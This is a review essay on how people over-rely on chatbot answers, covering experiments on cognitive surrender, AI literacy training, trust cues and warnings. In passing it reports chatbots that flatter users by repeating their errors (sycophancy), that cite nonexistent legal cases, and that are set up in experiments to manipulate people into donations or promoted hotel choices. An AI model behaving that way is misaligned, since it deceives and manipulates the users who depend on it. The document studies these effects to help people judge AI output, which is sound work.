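*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments in which people worked on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. Shaw and Nave also measured several of the participants' traits.

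In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when the AI was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, where they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using it to support one's own reasoning. However, the experiments recorded what people answered, not how much they thought. Someone who works on the bat-and-ball puzzle, wrongly arrives at 10 cents and then sees the AI agree would count as following wrong advice without having surrendered to it. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is therefore a better guide to the harm than the 80% of wrong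 AI answers that people followed.

Some personal traits predicted who followed the AI's wrong answers. In the first experiment, people one standard deviation higher in trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer after consulting the AI. People one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had about a quarter of the odds. People with a greater need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking more, consulted the AI less and solved more puzzles when it was wrong. But once they had consulted it, they were not significantly less likely to follow it.

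The results of the second experiment, which put some people under time pressure, seem less clear. Trust again predicted following the AI, but intelligence and need for cognition did not. That analysis combined right and wrong advice, though, and a good judge would follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong, so the total amount followed could stay the same. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments and looked only at wrong advice that people had consulted, both traits predicted more resistance to it.

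The trust result may reflect reverse causation. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so those who had relied on the AI and thought it had helped may have reported more trust as a result. Reverse causation is a less likely explanation for the intelligence result, since following a chatbot's advice on seven puzzles would hardly change someone's score on a separate reasoning test.

Motivation also mattered. In the third experiment, some people earned a bonus for each right answer and immediately learned whether they were right.

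| When people consulted the AI | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 88% | 92% |
| Wrong answers followed | 80% | 58% |
| d′ | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The rise in d′ means that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback, but participants improved without taking a course or learning how language models work. Some of what looks like poor evaluation skill in low-stakes experiments may therefore be lack of effort.

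### Knowing the subject

Fluid intelligence probably helped in these experiments because people who can solve a puzzle can also check its answer. By the same reasoning, a housing lawyer should notice a wrong deadline in a chatbot's answer more easily than a tenant would. But the experiments tested general reasoning, and none compared how experts and novices judged the same chatbot answers in the experts' field.

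Studies give mixed results on whether people who rate their own subject ability highly are better at judging answers. Koch describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, in which people reported thinking more critically about AI's output if they were more confident in their own abilities, and less critically if they trusted AI more. Koch also cites an experiment by Gaole He and colleagues with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject good advice. Confidence may encourage people to check an answer, but it can also make them dismiss a right one. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who thought they knew a topic were not clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who didn't, and the French pupils who felt more confident about science were worse at judging answers.

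In these studies, accurate judgement is linked more closely to being able to work out the answer than to feeling knowledgeable about the subject or about AI. Of the traits studied, reasoning ability has the clearest link with resisting wrong answers. Frequent users tend to trust chatbots more. People who said they understood language models tended to trust chatbots less in Edinburgh, but those who said so in the studies by Fernandes and colleagues were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. People who score higher on tests of AI knowledge tend to be less eager to use AI, but whether they also judge individual answers better is unknown. These links are all correlations, so experiments that teach people about AI are needed to show whether such knowledge improves their judgement.

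## Does training reduce over-reliance?

Training could reduce over-reliance by teaching people to recognise wrong answers, which would raise d′, the measure of how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. It could also just make them warier of every answer. Researchers have studied training ranging from a four-minute text to a 20-hour course, but few of their experiments can separate these two effects.

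### Reading about ChatGPT

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read a long or a short introduction to ChatGPT. Both versions described what ChatGPT does well. The long one also covered how it predicts words, how to write prompts and where it goes wrong, with screenshots of mistakes in maths and logic. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the long version and 0.9 minutes on the short one.

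The pupils then tried eight maths puzzles written for children four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four and wrong for the other four. The pupils either used the solution or picked their own answer from four options.

| | Long text | Short text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
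| d′, calculated from these averages | 0.37 | 0.73 |

The difference in over-reliance could easily be due to chance. With so few pupils, the results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. The difference in under-reliance was statistically significant (p = .025). The lower d′ could also be due to chance, but nothing in these averages suggests the long text improved pupils' judgement. It mainly made them less willing to accept ChatGPT's answers.

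The increase in under-reliance may partly come from how the researchers set up the choice. To discourage pupils from declining automatically, they removed ChatGPT's answer from the four options. A pupil who declined a right solution and then worked out the same answer alone couldn't select it, and still counted as under-reliant. The long text ended with a reminder that ChatGPT is not a replacement for thinking, so some pupils may have declined because they wanted to solve the puzzle themselves, not because they thought the solution was wrong.

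The task also gave pupils little chance to use what they had read. For example, the text advised them to ask the same question several times in slightly different words, but they were working from a screenshot and couldn't ask the chatbot anything.

Some errors were visible in the screenshots. In one solution, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still accepted its answer. Many pupils probably couldn't solve the puzzles themselves. When pupils rejected a wrong solution, they chose the right answer in only 22 of 69 cases, not much better than guessing among four options. Knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes in logic doesn't help such pupils find the mistake.

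Puppart and Aru link over-reliance to hasty thinking because pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers (r = −0.41). But these pupils also rejected more right answers (r = 0.35), so taking longer was associated with accepting fewer answers overall.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with more encouraging results. In one, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In the other, by Chiang and Yin, a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a real chatbot differently from the simulated systems in earlier studies.

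### Practising with prompts and answers

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils were introduced to how language models work and fail, discussed common faults in chatbot answers, and then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

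Two days later, 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. The problems came from the earlier French study in which pupils could barely tell good prompts from bad ones. Each problem again came with a precise or vague prompt that pupils could use or replace.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Precise prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
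| Vague prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Follow-up questions after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average d′ for prompts | 0.53 | 0.28 (not significant) |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Trained pupils accepted significantly fewer vague prompts, while the small difference for precise prompts could be due to chance. This suggests they had become more selective, but when Clerc and colleagues tested directly whether the workshop had affected acceptance of vague prompts more than precise ones, the result was not significant (p = .228). Some of the change may therefore be a general reluctance to use someone else's prompt.

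The evidence that the workshop improved prompting skill is stronger. When untrained pupils replaced a precise prompt with their own, their final answers were worse than when they used the suggested one. Trained pupils could replace a precise prompt without this loss, perhaps because they had learned which details to keep. Follow-up questions were also associated with better final answers, but only in the trained group.

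Trained pupils may also have become better at evaluating answers. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct depended more on whether the prompt had been precise or vague. But the researchers didn't collect the conversations, to protect pupils' privacy, so they couldn't compare each judgement with the answer the pupil had read. They also analysed only the prompts that pupils accepted, and the trained group had already rejected nearly half of the vague ones.

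The vague prompts tended to produce generic or incomplete answers, not false ones. Clerc and colleagues point out that the workshop didn't cover checking facts against other sources. A pupil who has learned to ask for more detail when an explanation of photosynthesis is thin may still believe a detailed explanation that is wrong.

The comparison between the groups is also weaker than in a randomised experiment. The researchers assigned whole classes according to their timetables and didn't measure pupils' science ability beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling. If the absent pupils were weaker or less motivated than the rest, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

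### Learning to write better prompts

Training focused on prompts can change how people work without clearly improving the result. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 29 science journalists in Switzerland a two-hour workshop with practical exercises. Before and after the workshop, the journalists used ChatGPT-3.5 to write a short social media post about a medical study.

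After the workshop, 20 of the 29 journalists gave ChatGPT context for the task, up from 12, and 21 refined their prompts step by step, up from 16. They rated their own expertise higher, at 3.72 out of 7, up from 3.38. Their average rating of ChatGPT's helpfulness fell from 4.93 to 4.76, a difference that could be chance. Some complained that the output was untrustworthy or read like a school essay. The workshop hadn't covered these faults, so the researchers think the journalists noticed them through repeated use.

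Four academics scored the posts for accuracy and depth without knowing which ones the journalists had written after training. Posts about psychiatric hospitalisation improved from an average of −1.31 to −0.69, but posts about gun violence got worse, from 0.13 to −0.62. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the training suited one topic better than the other.

A simpler explanation is that one group of journalists may have been better at the task. Half of the journalists wrote about hospitalisation first and gun violence second, and the other half did the reverse. Those who started with gun violence scored higher on both topics. Averaged over the two topics, the score was −0.59 before training and −0.66 after. The study had no untrained group, and it measured the accuracy of the finished posts, not whether journalists noticed ChatGPT's errors.

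Prompt training may do harm when the chatbot is wrong. In a larger experiment, researchers randomly assigned consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering. One task was a brand strategy case that the researchers chose because GPT-4 could not do it well. According to Harvard's D3 Institute, 84.5% of the consultants without AI answered it correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the overview.

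One of the researchers, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". That could explain why GPT-4 lowered accuracy, but not why the overview seems to have lowered it further. Better prompts may have produced more convincing wrong answers, or consultants may have trusted the answers more because they had written the prompts more skilfully. A single task on which the AI tends to fail can't show whether the overview weakened people's judgement or only made them more willing to accept the AI's advice. That willingness would have helped on tasks that GPT-4 handled well.

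Prompts can also lead a chatbot to repeat the user's mistakes, and the repetition then looks like independent confirmation. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 adults with little chatbot experience to rank items in imaginary survival scenarios, discuss their ranking with GPT-4o and then submit a final version. The more wrong items people put in their first ranking, the more wrong items GPT-4o recommended. When it repeated more of their errors, their final rankings were less accurate.

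Halfway through the study, all participants watched a video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users. One group then learned general rules for writing clear prompts. The other group learned to leave assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. This more specific advice made GPT-4o less likely to put wrong items in the same positions as the user had. But it didn't reduce the share of users' wrong items that GPT-4o repeated, and people's final rankings were no more accurate.

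The advice may have had so little effect because participants had to show GPT-4o some of their thinking to discuss it. A tenant can more easily keep an assumption out of the prompt, because they can ask "What is the deadline?" instead of "The deadline is 30 days, isn't it?"

### Learning when to be careful

People can also learn which questions not to ask a chatbot. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see a short animation, a set of images or no educational material. They then asked participants how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT various health questions, including higher-risk ones, defined as those that would typically need a clinician's interpretation.

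The preprint of *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* reports that an animation and images each increased people's knowledge of ChatGPT and lowered their trust in its responses. Among the 592 people in the analysis, intentions to ask higher-risk questions averaged 2.42 out of 5 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12 without either. Intentions to ask lower-risk questions didn't measurably change.

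This change is more selective than the one in Estonia, where pupils became warier of right answers. However, it concerns only which questions participants would ask a chatbot. They didn't judge any answers, so the trial can't show whether they became better at recognising wrong ones. They also reported only their intentions, and someone worried about a symptom at midnight may ask anyway. Whether not asking would help them depends on what they do instead. Calling a nurse is probably an improvement, but in the Oxford trial people who mostly searched Google did no better than people who used chatbots.

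A different approach is to teach people how chatbots become persuasive. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a tutorial in which people act as a language model in training. They choose likely next words, imitate model answers and learn which replies earn a reward. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. The 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or recommended hotels while promoting some as "featured".

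People who had done the tutorial had 42% lower odds of giving money or choosing a promoted hotel (p = .045). For example, if half of the comparison group had gone along with the chatbot, about 37% of the tutorial group would have done so. Before these conversations, trust in AI had fallen by about 0.4 points out of 7 in both groups, so a general loss of trust doesn't explain the difference in behaviour.

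Resisting persuasion is not the same as avoiding over-reliance, since giving to charity isn't a mistake. The chatbot had less success with the tutorial group in all three situations, including the donation, which looks like general resistance. However, among people who gave money, the tutorial group gave more to the charity (an average of $72, compared with $63) and less to the chatbot that stated no cause ($43, compared with $61). Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that people distinguished between the requests, but the evidence is weak because relatively few people gave money when no cause was stated.

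Warnings about a particular system's limits may have only a small effect. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied an image classifier for skin cancer, not a chatbot. They gave each of 418 UK adults one of five introductions to it. Some introductions included examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and one also warned that slightly rotating or blurring a photo could change the result. Each participant then saw one of five sets of 15 predictions and rated how much they trusted each prediction.

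Positive and negative examples both made little difference. The warning affected ratings of individual predictions, but not consistently. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people saw mattered much more than the introduction, because the set of predictions accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration and the introduction for about 3%.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of what people saw. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between a person's trust and the accuracy of the set of predictions they received. Someone who rated their trust in every prediction at 70 out of 100 would therefore look well calibrated with a 70% accurate set and badly calibrated with a 50% accurate one, without having noticed how accurate the predictions were. Neither the set nor the introduction had much influence on how far people trusted the classifier,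 accounting for about 6% and 5% of the variation in trust ratings, respectively.

### Trained doctors and wrong advice

Wrong advice can mislead even experts who have had longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

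The physicians who received the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, they still got the diagnosis right in about 62% of those, which means many of them must have ignored or corrected the errors. Only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

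Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost far more than 12 points, or about the same. Training did leave room for improvement. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, whose scores rose by 7.6 points when the researchers added accuracy ratings for each case and a reminder of ChatGPT's overall accuracy.

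### Why the results differ

These experiments produced conflicting results partly because they measured different things. Of those that compared people with different training, only the Estonian one recorded how often people accepted answers that were definitely right and how often they accepted answers that were definitely wrong.

| Study | Training | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
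| Puppart and Aru | Four-minute text | Right and wrong answers accepted |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop on prompts and answers | Vague prompts accepted, follow-up questions, judgements of answers |
| Bashardoust and colleagues | Two-hour workshop on prompts | Self-rated expertise, helpfulness, quality of posts |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Two videos | Errors repeated by the chatbot, accuracy of final rankings |
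| Ayre and colleagues | Animation or images | Intention to ask health questions |
| Fan and colleagues | Role-play tutorial | Giving money or choosing a promoted hotel |

Practice might also work better than reading. The French workshop lasted about 30 times as long as the Estonian pupils' reading, and its pupils practised the same kinds of decisions that they later faced in the test. But the two studies also differed in pupils' ages, subject and outcome, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of practice. The journalists also practised, for two hours, with no clear gain in accuracy. They mostly practised improving prompts, whereas the French pupils also practised judging answers. If these are separate skills, people may need to practise both. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course in which medical students attend a lecture on AI's limits, then practise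 diagnosing cases with a chatbot's help.

General warnings may fail because people don't know when to apply them. The Estonian pupils read that ChatGPT makes mistakes in maths and logic, which gave them a reason to doubt all eight solutions. A more specific check, for impossible values, would have exposed the object that weighed −200 grams. For the tenant, "chatbots make mistakes" is less useful than "check which country's law the letter cites". The health trial supports this to some extent, since people learned to be wary of one type of question without becoming warier of the others. But the survival rankings show that specific advice isn't always enough, because people also need to know the subject well enough to carry out the check.

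Small samples make it hard to choose between these explanations. The researchers observed a 7-point fall in over-reliance with the Estonian text. If that were the true effect, they would have needed about 250 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, but they had 19 and 17. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that a short text can't help. However, even a 7-point fall would leave pupils accepting nearly half of the wrong answers.

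Motivation may matter as much as instruction. The bonus and immediate feedback in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment raised d′, but neither the Estonian text nor the French workshop measurably raised it. The Estonian pupils' only incentive was a lottery for gift cards, and the French pupils' work didn't count towards their grades, so some may not have bothered to check the chatbot's answers.

It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. Clerc and colleagues waited two days before testing pupils, while most other researchers tested people straight after teaching them. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) describes the same gap in AI courses for teachers. Evaluations mostly compare attitudes and confidence before and after a workshop, and there is little evidence of what teachers do with AI afterwards. Questionnaires can't supply that evidence, since in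 the French study pupils' answers about AI had almost no relationship with the quality of their final work (r = 0.01).

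## Which mental shortcuts turn an answer's appearance into trust?

People who know that chatbots make mistakes may still be unable to find them, so they may judge an answer by how it looks. For example, a tenant who knows no housing law can see that a chatbot's letter is well written, sounds professional and mentions an Act of Parliament. These features may make the letter easier to believe, even though they don't prove that the deadline it gives is right.

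### From cue to judgement

An influential account of this process is older than today's chatbots. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, set out to explain how young people judge the credibility of websites and other digital media. The explanation is a chain:

affordance → cue → heuristic → judgement of quality → judgement of credibility

An affordance is something a technology makes possible, such as reading text aloud. It supplies cues, visible or audible features such as the voice. A cue can trigger a heuristic, a mental shortcut such as "experts can be trusted", which leads to a judgement. MAIN stands for four groups of affordances: modality (text, sound or pictures), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity (how the system responds to the user) and navigability (how the user finds their way around).

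According to Sundar, a cue has this effect only if the person notices it and the shortcut comes readily to mind and seems relevant. The name of a law probably meets all three conditions in a letter about a deposit, but in a birthday poem the shortcut would seem irrelevant.

The MAIN model builds on earlier theories of persuasion, including Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model. In that model, people can examine what a message says (the central route) or respond to features such as its length or the speaker's attractiveness (the peripheral route). The central route takes more effort, so people are more likely to take it when the subject matters to them and they know enough to follow the argument. But Sundar points out that people can also use a heuristic deliberately while they examine the content, as a lawyer might when deciding which of ten claims to check first.

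### Five shortcuts

The first shortcut is to treat good writing as a sign of knowledge. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that people equate correct grammar, relevance and a smooth conversation with intelligence and reliability. This works to some extent with people, since someone who explains housing law clearly has probably studied it, but it fails with chatbots because they can write just as clearly when they give a false deadline.

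People using the authority heuristic infer that a statement is accurate because it comes from a named expert or official body. In one of Sundar's examples, young people accept advice on safe sex because the American Medical Association endorses it. That endorsement is real, but a chatbot can name an organisation that has not backed its answer or cite a court case that does not exist, as the lawyers who filed six such cases discovered.

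People may also trust a chatbot because they assume that machines are objective and precise, with no ideology or favourites. This shortcut is called the machine heuristic. Sundar describes an experiment in which people read identical online news stories and rated them more highly when they thought a computer had selected them than when they thought news editors had. Assuming objectivity and precision is reasonable with a pocket calculator, but much less so with a language model, which learns from text that people wrote and from ratings that reward agreement with the user.

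A voice, a name or a friendly tone can give a chatbot social presence, making people feel that they are dealing with somebody. They may then trust it as they would a helpful person. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes between believing that a model has experiences, such as emotions, and believing that it is intelligent. Either belief could affect trust. But a warm tone is a poor reason to trust an answer, because a chatbot can produce one whether or not the answer is correct. A human adviser can also be friendly and wrong, but may at least worry about having to face the client again.

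Finally, people may take length and detail as signs of effort. Sundar mentions a similar heuristic, "length implies strength", but doesn't list one for effort. A ten-page report takes a person hours to write, but a chatbot can produce one in seconds. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more trusting without helping them spot errors.

### Changing the cue but not the answer

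Researchers can test whether a cue affects trust by changing it while keeping the information the same. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 US adults send a simulated chatbot 20 prewritten questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

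People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate and the system as more human-like, although human-likeness rose by less than one point on a scale with a maximum of 25. The voice had no measurable effect on how trustworthy they found the system overall, how risky they thought an error would be, or whether they intended to check the answers elsewhere. The word "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate, with no clear effect overall. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 1,530 US adults. The effect of the voice didn't measurably differ between generations, though adults under 27 trusted the system less than older adults.

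In the 2024 experiment, people who found the system more human-like also tended to find it more trustworthy. The voice raised ratings of human-likeness but did not measurably raise ratings of trustworthiness. The two ratings may be correlated because some people rate generously on both scales, or the voice may have changed human-likeness too little to have a visible effect on trust.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025), broader human-like design led people to send more messages, an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation, but it didn't raise trust for everyone. In an exploratory analysis, Brazilian participants reported higher trust, which suggests that people in different places can interpret the same cue differently.

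Making an assistant look capable also seems to have a limited effect. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 US Reddit users an AI panel beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. For some people the panel only summarised the post, and for others it also tagged the topic and checked facts. About half the participants also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

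The panel with three functions made the assistant seem more versatile, with a standardised effect of 0.40. Its effects on perceived intelligence (0.13) and on trust in the assistant's ability (0.11), integrity (0.09) and benevolence (0.04) were much smaller, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The explanation didn't measurably affect perceived intelligence (−0.02) or, after correction, any kind of trust. An experiment of this size can miss small effects, but these results give little support to the idea that people trust an assistant more when they see a few extra features.

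Every version of the assistant looked equally human-like, but people differed in how human-like they found it. Among people who considered it equally intelligent, those who found it more human-like were more likely to believe that it had their interests at heart, but not measurably more likely to think it honest or competent. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that social presence may mostly affect whether people think a chatbot is on their side, which doesn't help them much in judging whether a legal deadline it gives them is correct.

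In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), the confidence level a chatbot displayed had a statistically significant but tiny effect on trust (partial η² = .004).

### When decisions change but trust doesn't

A cue can also affect what people do without affecting how much they say they trust the chatbot. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 US investors to rank three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with a chatbot based on GPT-5.4 and then rank them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. They had chosen companies that an investor could reasonably rank in any order, so there was no correct answer.

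The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation. For half the participants, the chatbot matched its tone, punctuation and reply length to their personality. Independently, for half the participants, it tied its arguments to their circumstances and values, such as their job, age or income. The financial evidence stayed the same throughout.

| | Style not matched | Style matched | No personal context | Personal context |
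|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Places moved towards the chatbot's ranking | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influenced, out of 7 | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the advice was right, out of 7 | 5.46 | 5.35 | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trust in performance, out of 7 | 5.32 | 5.33 | 5.25 | 5.41 |

People noticed the matched style, but it had no reliable effect on their decisions or ratings. Changed rankings rose from 40.8% to 53.3%, but the rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Rahman and colleagues also ruled out effects on trust larger than 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, although they chose that limit after collecting the data. Sounding like the user therefore doesn't seem to be a strong cue, at least in a single conversation.

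Personal context had a much larger effect on decisions. People who received it changed their rankings far more often and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the chatbot as more trustworthy or its advice as more correct.

It's less clear that people were taking a shortcut. Someone close to retirement has good reason to avoid risk, so an argument that mentions their age may be relevant and not just flattering. Personal context also led people to move companies by an extra 0.70 places in total, but brought their rankings only 0.50 places closer to the chatbot's. Some people may have been reconsidering their own priorities instead of following the chatbot's advice. The experiment had no correct ranking, so it can't show whether the changes were mistakes.

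### Does appearance matter more than transparency?

Gulati and Oliver argue that fluent language, social presence, quick and consistent responses, and ease of use explain users' trust better than the requirements in the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI, such as transparency, fairness and accountability. They suggest that more transparency could reduce trust, because people would learn about error rates and the use of their personal data. They propose thinking of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson who makes customers feel understood but works for the company that deploys it.

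Gulati and Oliver base their argument on earlier research rather than new experiments, and they call for more empirical work. To show that appearance matters more than transparency, researchers would have to vary both and compare the effects. Mao and colleagues did something similar when they varied the number of functions and the presence of an explanation, but neither reliably changed trust. The experiments with voices found higher ratings of accuracy but not higher trust overall.

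Fluency's effect on trust is particularly hard to test because nearly every answer from a current chatbot is fluent. Fluency may help explain why people trust chatbots in general, but it can't explain why someone believes one fluent answer and doubts another.

Two of the four drivers are also some evidence of quality. A user who has found a chatbot useful for months has reason to expect it to be useful again, even if they missed some of its errors. Consistency can be informative too. When a model gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, anyone who asked three times could have seen that its answers were unreliable.

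The salesperson comparison is more useful as a warning about motives. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* that warmth, competence and apparent understanding of the user all predicted trust across more than 2,000 interactions. A company could therefore have a commercial reason to make its chatbot warmer even if the answers stayed the same.

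### When a shortcut is sensible

Using a cue is reasonable if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 letters about tenants' deposits, and 80 give the right deadline. It states the deadline firmly, without "probably" or "you may want to check", in 64 of the 80 right letters and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Then 64 of the 72 firm letters are right (89%), compared with 16 of the 28 hedged ones (57%), so a tenant who knows no law would be wise to pay attention to the tone.

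If all 100 letters were equally firm, the tenant could learn nothing from their tone and could only assume that each had an 80% chance of being right. Fluency is now largely uninformative for the same reason. A shortcut that people learned from human writers can therefore stop working without anyone noticing, because the cue still looks the same.

Even when a cue changes people's judgements, researchers often can't tell which heuristic was responsible. Sundar says only that the machine heuristic "probably" explains why people preferred stories chosen by a computer. They might also have thought that a computer could search more stories. A voice might make an answer seem more accurate because it suggests a human presence, because it is pleasant, or because people pay more attention to what they both hear and read.

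The MAIN model makes this problem worse because it contains nearly 30 heuristics, some of which lead to opposite predictions. The realism heuristic implies that people will trust sound and video more than text. When several studies of students found that text produced more favourable ratings, Sundar suggested an "old-media heuristic", in which people associate text with the higher editorial standards of newspapers. Both ideas are plausible, but a theory that can explain either result after the fact doesn't predict much unless researchers measure which heuristic people used.

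Sundar suggests asking people about their rules of thumb, but acknowledges that this is harder for the ones they use automatically. Another test follows from the elaboration likelihood model. If people use a cue as a substitute for examining the answer, it should affect them less when a mistake would cost them money and they have time to check. Researchers would need to vary the cue, the correctness of the answer and the stakes in the same experiment, but most of the experiments above varied only the cue.

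### Does prompting skill protect people?

None of these experiments measured prompting skill, so we don't know whether people who write better prompts rely less on appearances. The evidence on related skills is mixed. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), digitally literate people did better when the chatbot was wrong, while people who trusted it more did worse. Rahman and colleagues found that less experienced investors felt more influenced by the chatbot, but experience didn't measurably change the effect of personalisation.

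Knowing more about AI may even make people more responsive to some cues. In an exploratory analysis by Mao and colleagues, the three functions made the assistant seem more versatile mainly to people who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge. The assistant did have more functions, so this wasn't an error, but it suggests that knowledgeable people notice what an interface displays.

Practice with prompts could make users less impressed by an answer's tone. Someone who has asked for the same paragraph in cheerful, formal and stern tones has seen that tone can be changed on request. But people who write good prompts also tend to get more polished, confident and well-tailored answers. They may then treat these qualities as evidence that an answer is reliable, even though their own prompts helped produce them.

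The tenant's improved prompt, for example, asked for a letter that was "polite but firm" and mentioned any legal deadline, so the chatbot may state the deadline firmly in all 100 letters. A tenant who still treats firmness as a good sign will think each letter has an 89% chance of being right, when the true figure is 80%. They will also lose the warning that a hesitant letter used to give.

The prompt also supplied the city, the amount and the moving date. These details may well improve the answer, but the tenant already knew them, so finding them in the letter doesn't show that the deadline is right. The experiment with investors suggests that this kind of tailoring can change decisions even when the evidence stays the same.

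The tenant can reduce the problem by separating the two requests. They could first ask the chatbot to give the deadline and the law it comes from, and to state any doubts plainly. They would then look up the law before asking the chatbot for a firm letter.

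## Do sources, explanations and warnings help people trust the right answers?

The tenant could look up the law more easily if the chatbot linked to it. Chatbots can also explain their answers, express doubt or remind users to check, and designers often hope these features will protect people from errors. To help people trust the right answers, a feature has to make them accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject more right ones, but few experiments measure both effects.

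### What people notice in an answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Each person answered three questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado, and could send as many messages as they liked. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of 48 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they ended up agreeing with it in nine. They were about as confident in those nine wrong answers (6.2 out of 7) as in the 33 right ones (6.0).

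The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong", and people tried the same questions again. People changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. The group was too small to measure precisely how much such prompts help, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

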